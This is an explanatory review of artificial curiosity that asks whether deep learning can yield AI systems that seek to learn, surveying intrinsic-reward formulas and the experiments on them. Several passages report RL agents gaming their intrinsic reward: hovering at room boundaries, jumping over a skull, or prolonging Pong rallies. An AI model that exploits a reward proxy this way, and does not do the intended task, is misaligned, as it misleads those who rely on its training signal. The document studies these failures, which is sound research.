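# Can deep learning produce systems that seek to learn, or is a different paradigm needed?

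## What it means for a machine to seek learning, and what counts as a paradigm

Artificial curiosity is the attempt to build machines that choose what to do because of what they will learn from it. Researchers in machine learning and robotics have worked on it for decades. It matters more now that companies give AI agents open-ended jobs such as scientific research, which involve deciding what is worth finding out. Almost all current AI uses deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples. People who want curious machines disagree about whether deep learning as practised today can produce a drive to learn, or whether a different approach is needed.

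*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot experiment that shows what such a drive would add. A humanoid robot is surrounded by several objects, including a ball it cannot reach. Its hand can push a joystick, the joystick moves a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball, but the robot starts with no information about these links. Suppose an engineer wants the ball to move forward as fast as possible and gives the robot a score proportional to the ball's forward speed. The standard method tries random variations on the arm's movements and adjusts towards those that score better. Nearly every random movement leaves the ball still and scores zero, so the method has nothing to adjust towards, and waiting for a lucky hit would take prohibitively long.

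In Forestier and colleagues' version, the robot set itself many goals, such as moving its hand in some direction or pushing a joystick. It spent its time on whichever goals it was currently getting better at and ignored the engineer's score. It played with its hand first, which led it to the joystick by accident, and practising with the joystick led it to the crane. Within a few hours it could move the ball.

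Both robots can learn, but the score-driven robot learns while it tries to raise its score, whereas the self-directed robot chooses each movement for what the movement will teach it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a curious agent as one that "acts to learn rather than learning while acting". A learning-seeking objective is one that makes an agent behave this way.

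### Ability, motive and purpose

A system can be able to learn without being motivated to, and it can also have the motive without much ability. For example, a language model may pick up the rules of an invented game from a page of examples but have no tendency to ask for such a page. A robot with a crude predictor may constantly seek out things it cannot yet predict and still learn very little. Most of the recent progress in AI has been in ability, which does not settle whether deep learning can produce the motive.

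A motive to learn may also serve some other goal. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review how animal researchers test whether it does. Instrumental information-seeking helps the animal get food or some other reward. Non-instrumental information-seeking brings no such gain. The usual test for it offers the animal two options, each followed by a short delay of, say, ten seconds and then by food or nothing. One option immediately shows a cue that reveals which outcome is coming, while the other reveals nothing until the delay ends. Nothing the animal does after seeing the cue changes the outcome. Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the informative option, and pigeons and starlings still choose it when it yields a fifth as much food.

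That behaviour looks like wanting information for its own sake, but researchers dispute this interpretation. The animals might simply like the cue that announces food, much as people enjoy good news. This explanation fits pigeons fairly well, since they show little interest in cues that only announce bad outcomes. It fits rats less well, because they prefer the informative option even when no salient cue announces the food. Anyone who tries to infer a machine's motive from its behaviour will face the same problem.

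Machine learning also distinguishes between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. An extrinsic reward is a score for success at a task set by someone outside the agent, such as the speed of the ball. An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own experience or internal state, with no outside task defining success. Researchers have proposed many formulas for intrinsic reward, and each fails in a different way. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, find that the two kinds of reward lie on a continuum.

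*Metacognition of curiosity* defines curiosity as a desire for non-instrumental information, and suggests that people may have acquired this desire, through evolution or during development, because information is generally useful. So an animal can want something for its own sake even though it has that desire because the desire served another end. Similarly, the self-directed robot's choices did not depend on the ball, but an engineer might have it choose that way because doing so gets the ball moved. When somebody claims that a system "wants" to learn, it helps to ask separately what its choices depend on now and why it came to choose that way.

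### The machinery

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output for a given input. To train the network, a training program measures the error in its output, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process. This procedure is called gradient descent.

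The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers apply deep learning in stages. In pretraining, a model works through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

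Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal marks the results as better or worse. In the general set-up, an agent finds its environment in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, $\pi$. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the problem as finding the policy that maximises

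$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ means $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the expression is the total reward the agent can expect up to time $T$ if it follows $\pi$. The number $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The formula works the same way whether $r$ is intrinsic or extrinsic. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen next, especially after the agent's own actions. Others choose actions directly from the state.

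A language-model agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a memory file, and feeds the results back to it. The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time, which consists of its instructions, what it has done so far, and the results. As this text accumulates, the model's predictions often get better even though its weights don't change, which is called in-context learning.

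*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares learning through changes to a model's weights with learning from a prompt. The experimenters train a model on twenty facts, one after another, changing its weights each time. They then ask questions without supplying the fact, so any effect of the training must be in the weights. For comparison, they give the original model the fact in its prompt. When they remove the prompt, that model is exactly as it was before.

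### Three things people mean by "the current paradigm"

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the basic values, methods and commitments of a science. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, apply the word to AI and see several paradigms since the field began in 1956, the most recent being deep learning and large language models. In the dispute over machines that seek to learn, people use the word for at least three things, and a fair amount of the disagreement is about which of them has to be replaced.

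People sometimes use "paradigm" to mean the tools of deep learning, which are neural networks trained by gradient descent. In this sense, leaving the paradigm would mean building learning machines out of something else.

Sometimes "paradigm" means the recipe by which engineers train a model in stages, freeze its weights and deploy it. Dupoux and colleagues criticize this recipe. They argue that engineers and data scientists do much of what a learner ought to do for itself, such as choosing the data, designing the error and reward functions, and deciding when to move to the next stage of training. In their view, learning is therefore "outsourced" to people, and the deployed model learns "essentially nothing".

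Companies have practical reasons to freeze a model's weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, outside sign-offs. These all refer to one exact set of weights, so a model that changes its weights loses its certification. Developers update models after release, but typically through further training that they run themselves.

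Exceptions to frozen weights are appearing. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that adjusts its own weights. They tested it by giving it a broken version to repair, and performance after the repair improved with model size. Repairing a deliberate fault is very different from seeking something new, but the result suggests that freezing weights is an industry habit rather than a requirement of neural networks.

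"Paradigm" can also mean the formal framework, in which an agent is something that maximises expected reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) breaks the framework into three tenets. The first is that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The second is that learning means optimising a policy in that environment, and the third is that the agent's goal is to maximise a single number. Abel and colleagues object that researchers using this framework tend to treat learning as something that ends when the agent finds the solution. They would rather treat it as adaptation without an endpoint.

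A proposal can break with one of these and keep the others. Dupoux and colleagues sketch an agent with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, which it uses to route data and switch the other parts between learning and acting. The agent would keep learning while it works, which breaks with the recipe. The proposal keeps the tools, since A and B cover the self-supervised networks and reinforcement learners that developers already use. It also keeps the framework, because an outer process tunes the whole design to score well on a fitness function that people write by hand.

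The self-directed robot, by contrast, had a learner that Oudeyer describes as memory-based, so it did not use deep learning's tools. But the rewards it pursued were of a kind that fits the standard framework. Whether either design counts as a new paradigm depends on which sense of "paradigm" is meant.

### Three ways to discover an objective

"Discovered" needs the same care, because a learning-seeking objective could come about in quite different ways.

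People can design a machine's tendency to seek learning. For example, researchers wrote the robot's rule of working on the goals where it is improving fastest, partly to model how children explore.

An outer search can also find the reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, ask which reward functions lead agents to evolutionary success across a range of environments. The designer defines success, and the search finds the reward that the agent pursues. Dupoux and colleagues propose a larger version of this two-loop method, known as bilevel optimisation. The inner loop is one agent's whole lifetime of learning, and the outer loop adjusts the design that agents start life with. They expect the search to need millions of simulated lifetimes, because each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point.

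Finally, the drive might arise as a by-product of training for something else. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing many different tasks, and it does better on them when it reads the manual first. Training could then produce a policy that reads manuals, tries out commands and asks questions, although nobody wrote a reward for learning. Singh and colleagues' search produces a reward function that people can inspect and give to another agent, whereas this training produces only a policy that behaves as if information mattered. People would need an experiment to find out whether that policy would look for information when it has no task.

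### Five commitments

Arguments about whether a given system is curious need a common standard, and Amayuelas and colleagues proposed one in November 2026. One of them is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did much of the early work on intrinsic rewards, so the standard comes from inside that tradition. It has five parts, which they call commitments:

- C1: The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output do not count.
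- C2: Those predictions improve during the current episode because of what the agent observes in it. Knowledge from pretraining, or from a fixed library of documents, does not count.
- C3: The agent's choice of action depends on where it expects its predictions to improve.
- C4: The improvement outlasts the context window in which it arose, and remains available for later choices.
- C5: The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

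An agent that meets C1 to C4 is curious in what Amayuelas and colleagues call the task-driven form, in which people give it a domain to investigate. C5 applies when nobody supplies the question. Amayuelas and colleagues connect this with the familiar division of scientific work into answering given questions and coming up with good ones. Roughly, C2 and C4 concern the ability to learn, and C3 and C5 concern the motive.

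In their example, two agents study a new material. One explores stochastically. It generates a varied batch of hypotheses, for instance by increasing the randomness of the model's output, tests them in arbitrary order, and adds the failed experiments to its context. It does not predict which experiment would most reduce its uncertainty. The curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses about the material (C1), works out what each implies for the experiments it could run, and picks the most informative experiment (C3). It then revises the hypotheses based on the result (C2) and uses the revised hypotheses to choose its next experiment (C4).

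If every hypothesis implies that the sample will melt at the same temperature, melting it won't help a curious agent choose between them. If the hypotheses differ on whether the sample conducts electricity when cold, the agent cools it to find out. An agent that chooses experiments at random may also use a memory, and may even reach the right answer sooner by luck.

The commitments allow the predictions to be stored in the weights, in a list of hypotheses written in plain English, or elsewhere. They are more restrictive about in-context learning, since C4 excludes an agent whose only learning disappears with its context. People who think a frozen model can be curious may not accept that. Amayuelas and colleagues also hold that current agents merely sample from a fixed distribution, but this claim is separate from the standard. Testing the commitments on a real system is a further problem.

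Four views of the dispute draw on these distinctions. The first is that today's training lacks only the right reward, so researchers should add an objective that rewards seeking to learn. The second is that no such objective is needed, because agents trained on ordinary rewards will come to seek information as a means of earning them. The third, held by Dupoux and colleagues among others, is that researchers must stop training models and then freezing them, because a model that no longer learns once deployed cannot act on a drive to learn. The fourth and most radical is that optimisation itself is the obstacle, because any fixed objective, even one that rewards learning, steers the search away from discoveries nobody thought to reward.

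## Formulas that reward learning, and how each one fails

If today's training lacks only the right reward, someone has to specify that reward, and researchers have been proposing candidates since about 1990. Most use a world model that keeps training on the agent's experience. Some reward the agent when the model's predictions are wrong and others when the predictions improve, and this difference strongly affects what the agent does.

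### Surprisal

The simplest candidate rewards the agent for being surprised. Let $p_t$ be the world model as it stands at time $t$. The agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then observes $s_{t+1}$. Its reward is the surprisal of that observation:

$$r_t=-\log_2 p_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

If the model gave the outcome a probability of 1, the surprisal is 0. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Computing surprisal requires only a predictor that outputs probabilities.

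*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent meant to seek out situations that its model predicts badly. The model trains on them and improves, so the reward there shrinks, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. Schmidhuber also recognised that where part of the world is random, the model keeps failing and the reward never shrinks, although there is nothing to learn. This is now known as the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent comes across a television showing static and never leaves it.

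Two boxes give a smaller, exact example of the problem. Box N holds a coin that the agent knows is fair, and a machine tosses it again before every look. Box L holds a coin that always lands the same way, but the agent doesn't know which way and gives heads and tails equal odds. Whichever box the agent opens first, it predicts heads and tails with equal probability, so the surprisal is 1 bit. But only the look into L reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Information gain, the expected size of that reduction, is 1 bit for L and 0 for N.

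| | Surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Box L, first look | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Box L, later looks | 0 | 0 |
| Box N, first look | 1 bit | 0 |
| Box N, later looks | 1 bit | 0 |

A surprise-seeking agent therefore ends up watching N for ever. It may never open L, because N already gives it one bit of surprise on every look. An agent that maximises information gain opens L once and then has no reason to look into either box again.

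Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general rule behind the table:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)\big]}_{\text{expected surprisal}}=\underbrace{I(s_{t+1};\theta\mid h_t)}_{\text{information gain}}+\underbrace{H(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,\theta)}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, including its latest action, and $\theta$ is the fixed facts that govern the environment, such as which way L's coin lands. The formula holds because expected surprisal is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation, and information gain is how much that uncertainty would fall if the agent learned $\theta$. The rest is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew $\theta$. Expected surprisal is all information gain on the first look into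 L and all noise on every look into N.

The identity also implies that surprisal is a good objective when all available actions are equally noisy, or none is noisy, because the action with the highest expected surprisal is then also the most informative. But the identity assumes that the agent updates its beliefs perfectly, and a real network makes further errors of its own.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

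Camera images are full of unpredictable detail. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will keep being surprised by the leaves, even though they don't affect it.

Their remedy uses two networks. The first, an inverse model, looks at the images before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. To do so it turns each image into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, called features. Nothing in its training encourages it to keep details that have no connection with the agent's actions. The second network, a forward model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The reward is the forward model's error, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

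$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

Squared error is still a form of surprisal, because the surprisal formula gives squared error, up to constants, when the prediction is a bell curve of fixed width.

Pathak and colleagues tested the reward in a maze built from the shooter game Doom. The agent scored only if it found a vest, which was about 350 steps away by the best route. An agent without curiosity and one that predicted pixels both never found it. The agent that predicted features reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. In an easier version, they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The feature-based agent still got a perfect score, but the pixel-based one struggled.

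They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no game reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies, probably because dying confined it to scenery it could already predict. But it never got past a pit that takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump, so it never saw what lay beyond and could get no reward from it.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

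A year later, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested forward-model error as a reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents trained without the game score. The experimenters also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded for every moment it stays alive will do well.

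The experimenters then used the game scores to check what the agents had learned. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose features came from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70%. Over most of the training period, the figures were 71% and 67%. Beating a random player is a low bar, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Among the best results, a Mario agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

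Curiosity raised scores because the actions that led to surprise also earned points. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each broken brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, whereas losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks surprise therefore breaks bricks and stays alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers deliberately use novelty to lead players onward. If so, the higher scores reflect the design of the games as much as the curiosity reward.

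In Pong, the curious agent's score levelled off while its games kept getting longer, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

The study also tested the noisy TV problem in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the farthest room. Without a television in the maze, agents that lacked curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Inverse-model features don't solve this version of the problem. The agent's own action changes the picture, so the picture helps the inverse model identify that action and is likely to be kept in its features.

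### Random network distillation

Several of the same researchers proposed a way around the noise problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguishes four causes of prediction error. The first, too little experience of similar cases, is the only one that is a reason to explore. The others are randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best fit.

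Their method starts with a network $f$ that has random weights and never trains. It turns each observation into a meaningless list of numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward:

$$r_t=\big\lVert\hat f(s_{t+1})-f(s_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

The right answer for a given image never varies, so the target has no randomness, and the second network has enough capacity to represent the first exactly. Its error therefore mostly measures how unfamiliar the image is. To check this with handwritten digits, the experimenters trained the second network, $\hat f$, on many zeros and varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit was smaller the more of them it had seen in training.

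The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles, with rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained on the game score plus the new bonus, and most runs used nearly two billion frames of play. The agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. One run with extra training visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

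For comparison, agents that earned their bonus from forward-model error averaged 400. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the player's previous action at random moments, so an agent on the boundary between two rooms couldn't know which room it would be in next. This unpredictability had the same effect as a television would have, and the trained agents went back and forth across the boundary.

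Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that these moments stayed rewarding because they remained rare in its experience. The agent also planned badly. The first level has six doors and four keys, each of which works once, and the last two doors stand one behind the other. To finish the level, the agent had to walk past easy doors to save keys, and it did so only by accident. In Pitfall!, another Atari game, it found no positive reward.

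If the coins in the two boxes look alike, an agent that has seen both faces many times gets almost no reward from either box. This keeps it from getting stuck on N, but the agent also gets almost no reward for finding out which way L's coin lands, because the formula measures whether a sight is familiar, not whether it could have been predicted.

Researchers kept using and modifying the method. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trains the target network as well. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used the 2018 version to explore Montezuma's Revenge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) compared intrinsic rewards from several families, on tasks ranging from noisy images of digits to noisy Atari games, and found that randomness in the environment made the existing methods perform worse. Its own method, which worked both with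 and without noise, was based on an idea from 1991.

### Learning progress

That idea was Schmidhuber's answer to the noise problem, which is to reward the improvement in the model instead of its error:

$$r_t=\log_2 p_{t+1}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log_2 p_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first term is how well the model predicts the observation after training on it, and the second is how well it predicted the same observation beforehand. For the first look into L, the probability of the observed face rises from one half to 1, so the reward is 1 bit. For N, the probability stays at one half, so the reward is 0.

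In Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment, an extra network estimated how reliable the world model was in each situation, and the agent earned reward when that estimate changed. The environment had 100 states and reacted partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the agent concentrated on states where its model could still improve.

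Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the idea for robots in the 2000s. The robot that learned to move a ball with a toy crane chose its goals by learning progress. Its surroundings included objects it could not control, such as another robot moving about. A robot that sought surprise might have watched the other robot indefinitely, but one that followed learning progress would leave it alone because practising on it brought no improvement.

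This reward also explains an observation by Daniel Berlyne and other psychologists that people are most attracted to intermediate novelty, somewhere between the familiar and the baffling. It was hard to say where that middle lay, but with learning progress nobody has to specify it, because neither familiar nor baffling things bring any improvement. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, add a feedback loop in which curiosity leads to learning and learning strengthens curiosity, which they call the learning progress hypothesis.

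Calculating this reward exactly takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to train its model on each observation and then test the model again. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no feasible way to do this, so they settled for prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* suggests that it is now feasible, at least for video games.

Another difficulty is that the reward depends on the learner as well as the world. If the agent's first hundred attempts at a skill show no improvement, the skill looks like static, and the agent gives up on it. The formula also uses only the latest observation, so an agent that forgets what it knew about L could look again and collect a second bit of reward for relearning it.

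### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extends the idea to everything the agent has ever observed. The agent stores its whole history $h$ and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Write $C(h;m)$ for the number of bits needed to store $h$ with the help of a model $m$. The reward is the number of bits that a better model saves:

$$r_t=C(h;\,m_{\text{old}})-C(h;\,m_{\text{new}})$$

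Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that lets someone record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits. An unusually large saving counts as a discovery. An agent in a dark room gets no reward because its history is already as short as it can be, and an agent facing static gets none because no model can shorten its history. Forgetting doesn't help either, since losing an old regularity makes the stored history longer again.

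Schmidhuber builds a theory of taste on this. In this theory, an observer finds the thing with the shortest description beautiful among comparable things, but finds it interesting only while its description is still getting shorter. He applies the theory to faces, music and jokes, and these applications are suggestive but hard to test.

A compressor can also miss real patterns. The digits of π look random to a learner that only counts how often one digit follows another, yet a short program generates all of them. An agent with such a learner would lose interest in π, even though a better learner would find it very interesting.

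An agent that uses its whole history has to re-encode it to find out how many bits it has saved. In 2008 Schmidhuber listed doing this accurately and with little computation as a task for future work, and it is still a problem. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) notes that measuring the progress from a single piece of data may take a full round of training. A network could be trained to predict the progress, but it would need examples of measured progress, which take that same computation to produce. The paper instead investigates whether an agent can use how much it has learned so far to estimate how much is left to learn.

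### Information gain

Elmoznino and colleagues trace information gain back to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. It applies to an agent that keeps a probability for every hypothesis $\theta$ about how the world works. The reward is the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

$$r_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta\mid h_t,s_{t+1})\,\big\Vert\,p(\theta\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

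$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For box L, the belief in the correct hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 1, so the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit. Averaged over possible observations, this reward is the information-gain term in the surprisal identity, so noise contributes nothing to it. Of the formulas here, this reward comes closest to defining what a system that seeks to learn should want.

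It is also very hard to compute. Updating the beliefs correctly means adding up the predictions of every hypothesis, weighted by its probability. With a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis, and nobody can compute that sum. Planning adds to the difficulty, because the computation needed to find the most informative sequence of actions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

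Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use an approximation. They give each weight in the world model a bell curve, with a mean and a width, instead of a single value. After each observation they calculate how far the curves would shift, and add that shift to the ordinary reward:

$$r'_t=r_t+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\big\Vert\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the approximate belief, $\phi$ now stands for the means and widths of the curves, and $\eta$ sets how much exploring counts. The tests used simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as getting an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents that explored by random movements almost never reached the goal, and agents that earned a bonus for prediction error also did badly. Agents with the information-gain bonus succeeded in most cases.

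Houthooft and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, compression progress is the same divergence with its two arguments swapped. Choosing one over the other made no significant difference in their experiments. So the two families are more closely related than their formulas make them look.

The quality of the approximation matters, though. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) repeated the sparse-reward experiments with a better way of estimating the beliefs, and the agents explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks. When agents learned from images, the cruder prediction-error bonus could score higher than the information-gain bonus. In the easier of the two fixed-start Doom mazes, Pathak and colleagues report average scores of 46% for information gain and 100% for their own prediction-error bonus. The two agents used different learning algorithms,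 which may account for some of the difference, but the result helps explain why researchers so often chose prediction error even though it is less principled.

### Empowerment

Empowerment drops the idea of learning from observations and rewards an agent for having control. The usual formula is

$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that results. It measures how much information the agent could send into its own future by choosing what to do. When actions have certain results, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot in the middle of a room that can step in four directions has $\log_2 4=2$ bits. In a corner, where two of the steps only bump it into a wall, it can reach three states, counting the one it is already in, and has about 1.6 bits.

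To compute empowerment, the agent needs a model of what its actions do and must search over ways of choosing them, which takes a lot of computation when it looks many steps ahead. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that one can restate empowerment as an interest in places where the agent's actions are a compressed description of what comes next.

An agent that maximises empowerment keeps its options open and avoids traps. It ignores a television that changes channel at random, since it can't control the result. But an agent standing at a panel of 1,000 buttons, each of which lights its own lamp, gets about 10 bits of empowerment, and keeps getting 10 bits long after it has learned what every button does. Houthooft and colleagues repeat an earlier observation that empowerment "does not explicitly favor exploration". Empowerment rewards an agent for being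 able to do things, and rewards learning only as a means to that.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied hypothetical agents that seek only knowledge and have unlimited computing power. Such an agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture, $\xi$, of every environment that a computer program could produce. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two versions. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected surprisal, $-\log\xi$, of everything it will observe up to some horizon. The information-seeking agent maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in.

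In deterministic worlds the two versions coincide, as expected from the surprisal identity, because the noise term is zero. In random worlds the entropy-seeker gets distracted by noise. This noisy TV problem comes from the objective, so unlimited computing power doesn't fix it.

In any deterministic world that a program could produce, both agents eventually choose as well as the best possible policy would, though the result sets no limit on how long this takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that, unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, these agents never have to weigh exploring against collecting a reward, because exploring is their only goal. But no computer can calculate $\xi$ exactly, so nobody can build these agents as described.

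### Which bits are worth having

The experiments since 1991 support at least part of the view that deep learning needs only a new reward. People can write objectives that reward learning, and ordinary neural networks can train on workable versions of them. But the versions that take little computation mostly measure error or unfamiliarity, and agents found ways to keep those high without learning much, such as hovering between two rooms or jumping over a skull. Rewards that track learning itself avoid some of these failures but take far more computation to estimate.

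Even a perfect estimate of information gain would not account for how much the information matters. In a warehouse with a million copies of box L, each with its own coin, an agent that maximises information gain could open boxes for years and learn something true from every one. The thousandth coin would earn it as much reward as one bit of evidence about whether a drug works.

Schmidhuber's 2008 paper explicitly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and it sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. That assumption was fairly safe in the Atari experiments because game designers had filled the screen with things worth finding. An agent that has to choose its own questions in a laboratory doesn't have that help, and none of these formulas measures whether a question matters.

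## The view that a new objective added to today's training is enough

Older curious agents started with no knowledge of the world. An agent exploring Montezuma's Revenge couldn't use the fact that keys open doors, so it could rate a room only by how unfamiliar it looked. Before a language model takes its first action, it has been trained on a great deal of text about keys and doors, and on many pages in which people explain what they find interesting or important.

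The most optimistic view in the dispute starts from this difference. It holds that pretraining supplies both background knowledge and a rough sense of what matters, which formulas such as information gain don't capture. A new objective would then only need to direct the model toward what it doesn't know yet. Developers already reward models for code that passes its tests, and they could reward them for learning in much the same way.

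Amayuelas and colleagues deny that current agents are curious. They also list this head start among the main differences between language-model agents and older ones, though under their second commitment it doesn't count as learning.

### Hypotheses in plain English

In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) built a system that explores a text game with no score and writes down how the game works. In the game, water turns a carrot seed into a carrot, a grown plant turns a baby cow into a cow, and a baby elephant needs two plants to grow up.

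The system repeats the following cycle 400 times. A small neural network, the explorer, plays the game and passes on 150 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the change that followed. A language model reads these and writes a new set of hypotheses, $H$, in plain English. To score $H$, a second copy of the same model, with $H$ in its prompt, assigns a probability $P(s'\mid s,a,H)$ to each observed change. The score is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities.

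The new hypotheses replace the old ones if they score better. If they score worse by an amount $d$, they are still accepted with probability $e^{-d}$, so hypotheses that score 2 lower are accepted about 14% of the time. Accepting some worse hypotheses helps the search get out of dead ends. Finally, the explorer trains with the surprisal of each transition under the current hypotheses as its reward, which leads it to look for events that the hypotheses explain badly. Those events become the evidence for the next revision, and the language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

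Levy and colleagues tested whether the model ranked the right outcome among its top three. Without hypotheses, it never did in cases of growing a plant or an animal. With hypotheses from the surprise-seeking explorer, it succeeded in 74% of plant cases, 29% of large-animal cases and 2% of small-animal cases. These figures are rough because the test set contained only nine cases of growing an animal.

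They also tried learning progress as the reward, measured as the change in a transition's log probability from one set of hypotheses to the next. It did much worse than surprisal, although in theory it should do better because it ignores noise. On a scale where 0 means predicting no better than with no hypotheses and 1 means perfect prediction throughout, surprisal scored about 0.6 on each of the three growing tasks. Random exploration scored between 0.34 and 0.44, and learning progress between −0.07 and 0.16.

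This happened because learning progress can be above zero only when the hypotheses change. The system accepted about 20% of new hypotheses early on but only about 2% later, so the explorer received almost no reward and its behaviour became random. Averaging the progress over six categories of event, defined by hand, raised the scores to between 0.42 and 0.52.

The game also favored surprisal in two ways. Nothing in it was random, so the noisy TV problem didn't arise. And it describes complicated events in longer sentences, which a language model finds less probable, so the reward happened to rise with difficulty. Levy and colleagues don't expect the reward to follow difficulty this way in more complex environments. Their result is evidence that learning progress is hard to estimate, but it is little evidence about whether a system should seek it.

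Many of the hypotheses copied examples from the game, and when the experimenters reworded the game's descriptions, the hypotheses no longer helped with growing anything. For comparison, the experimenters trained the language model's weights on the same transitions. That model was perfect on the original test, and after the rewording it still got 67% of the large-animal cases right, but only 7% of the plant cases. The system used Phi-3-mini, a small model, and preliminary runs with a larger one produced better hypotheses, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

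### Predicting one's own progress

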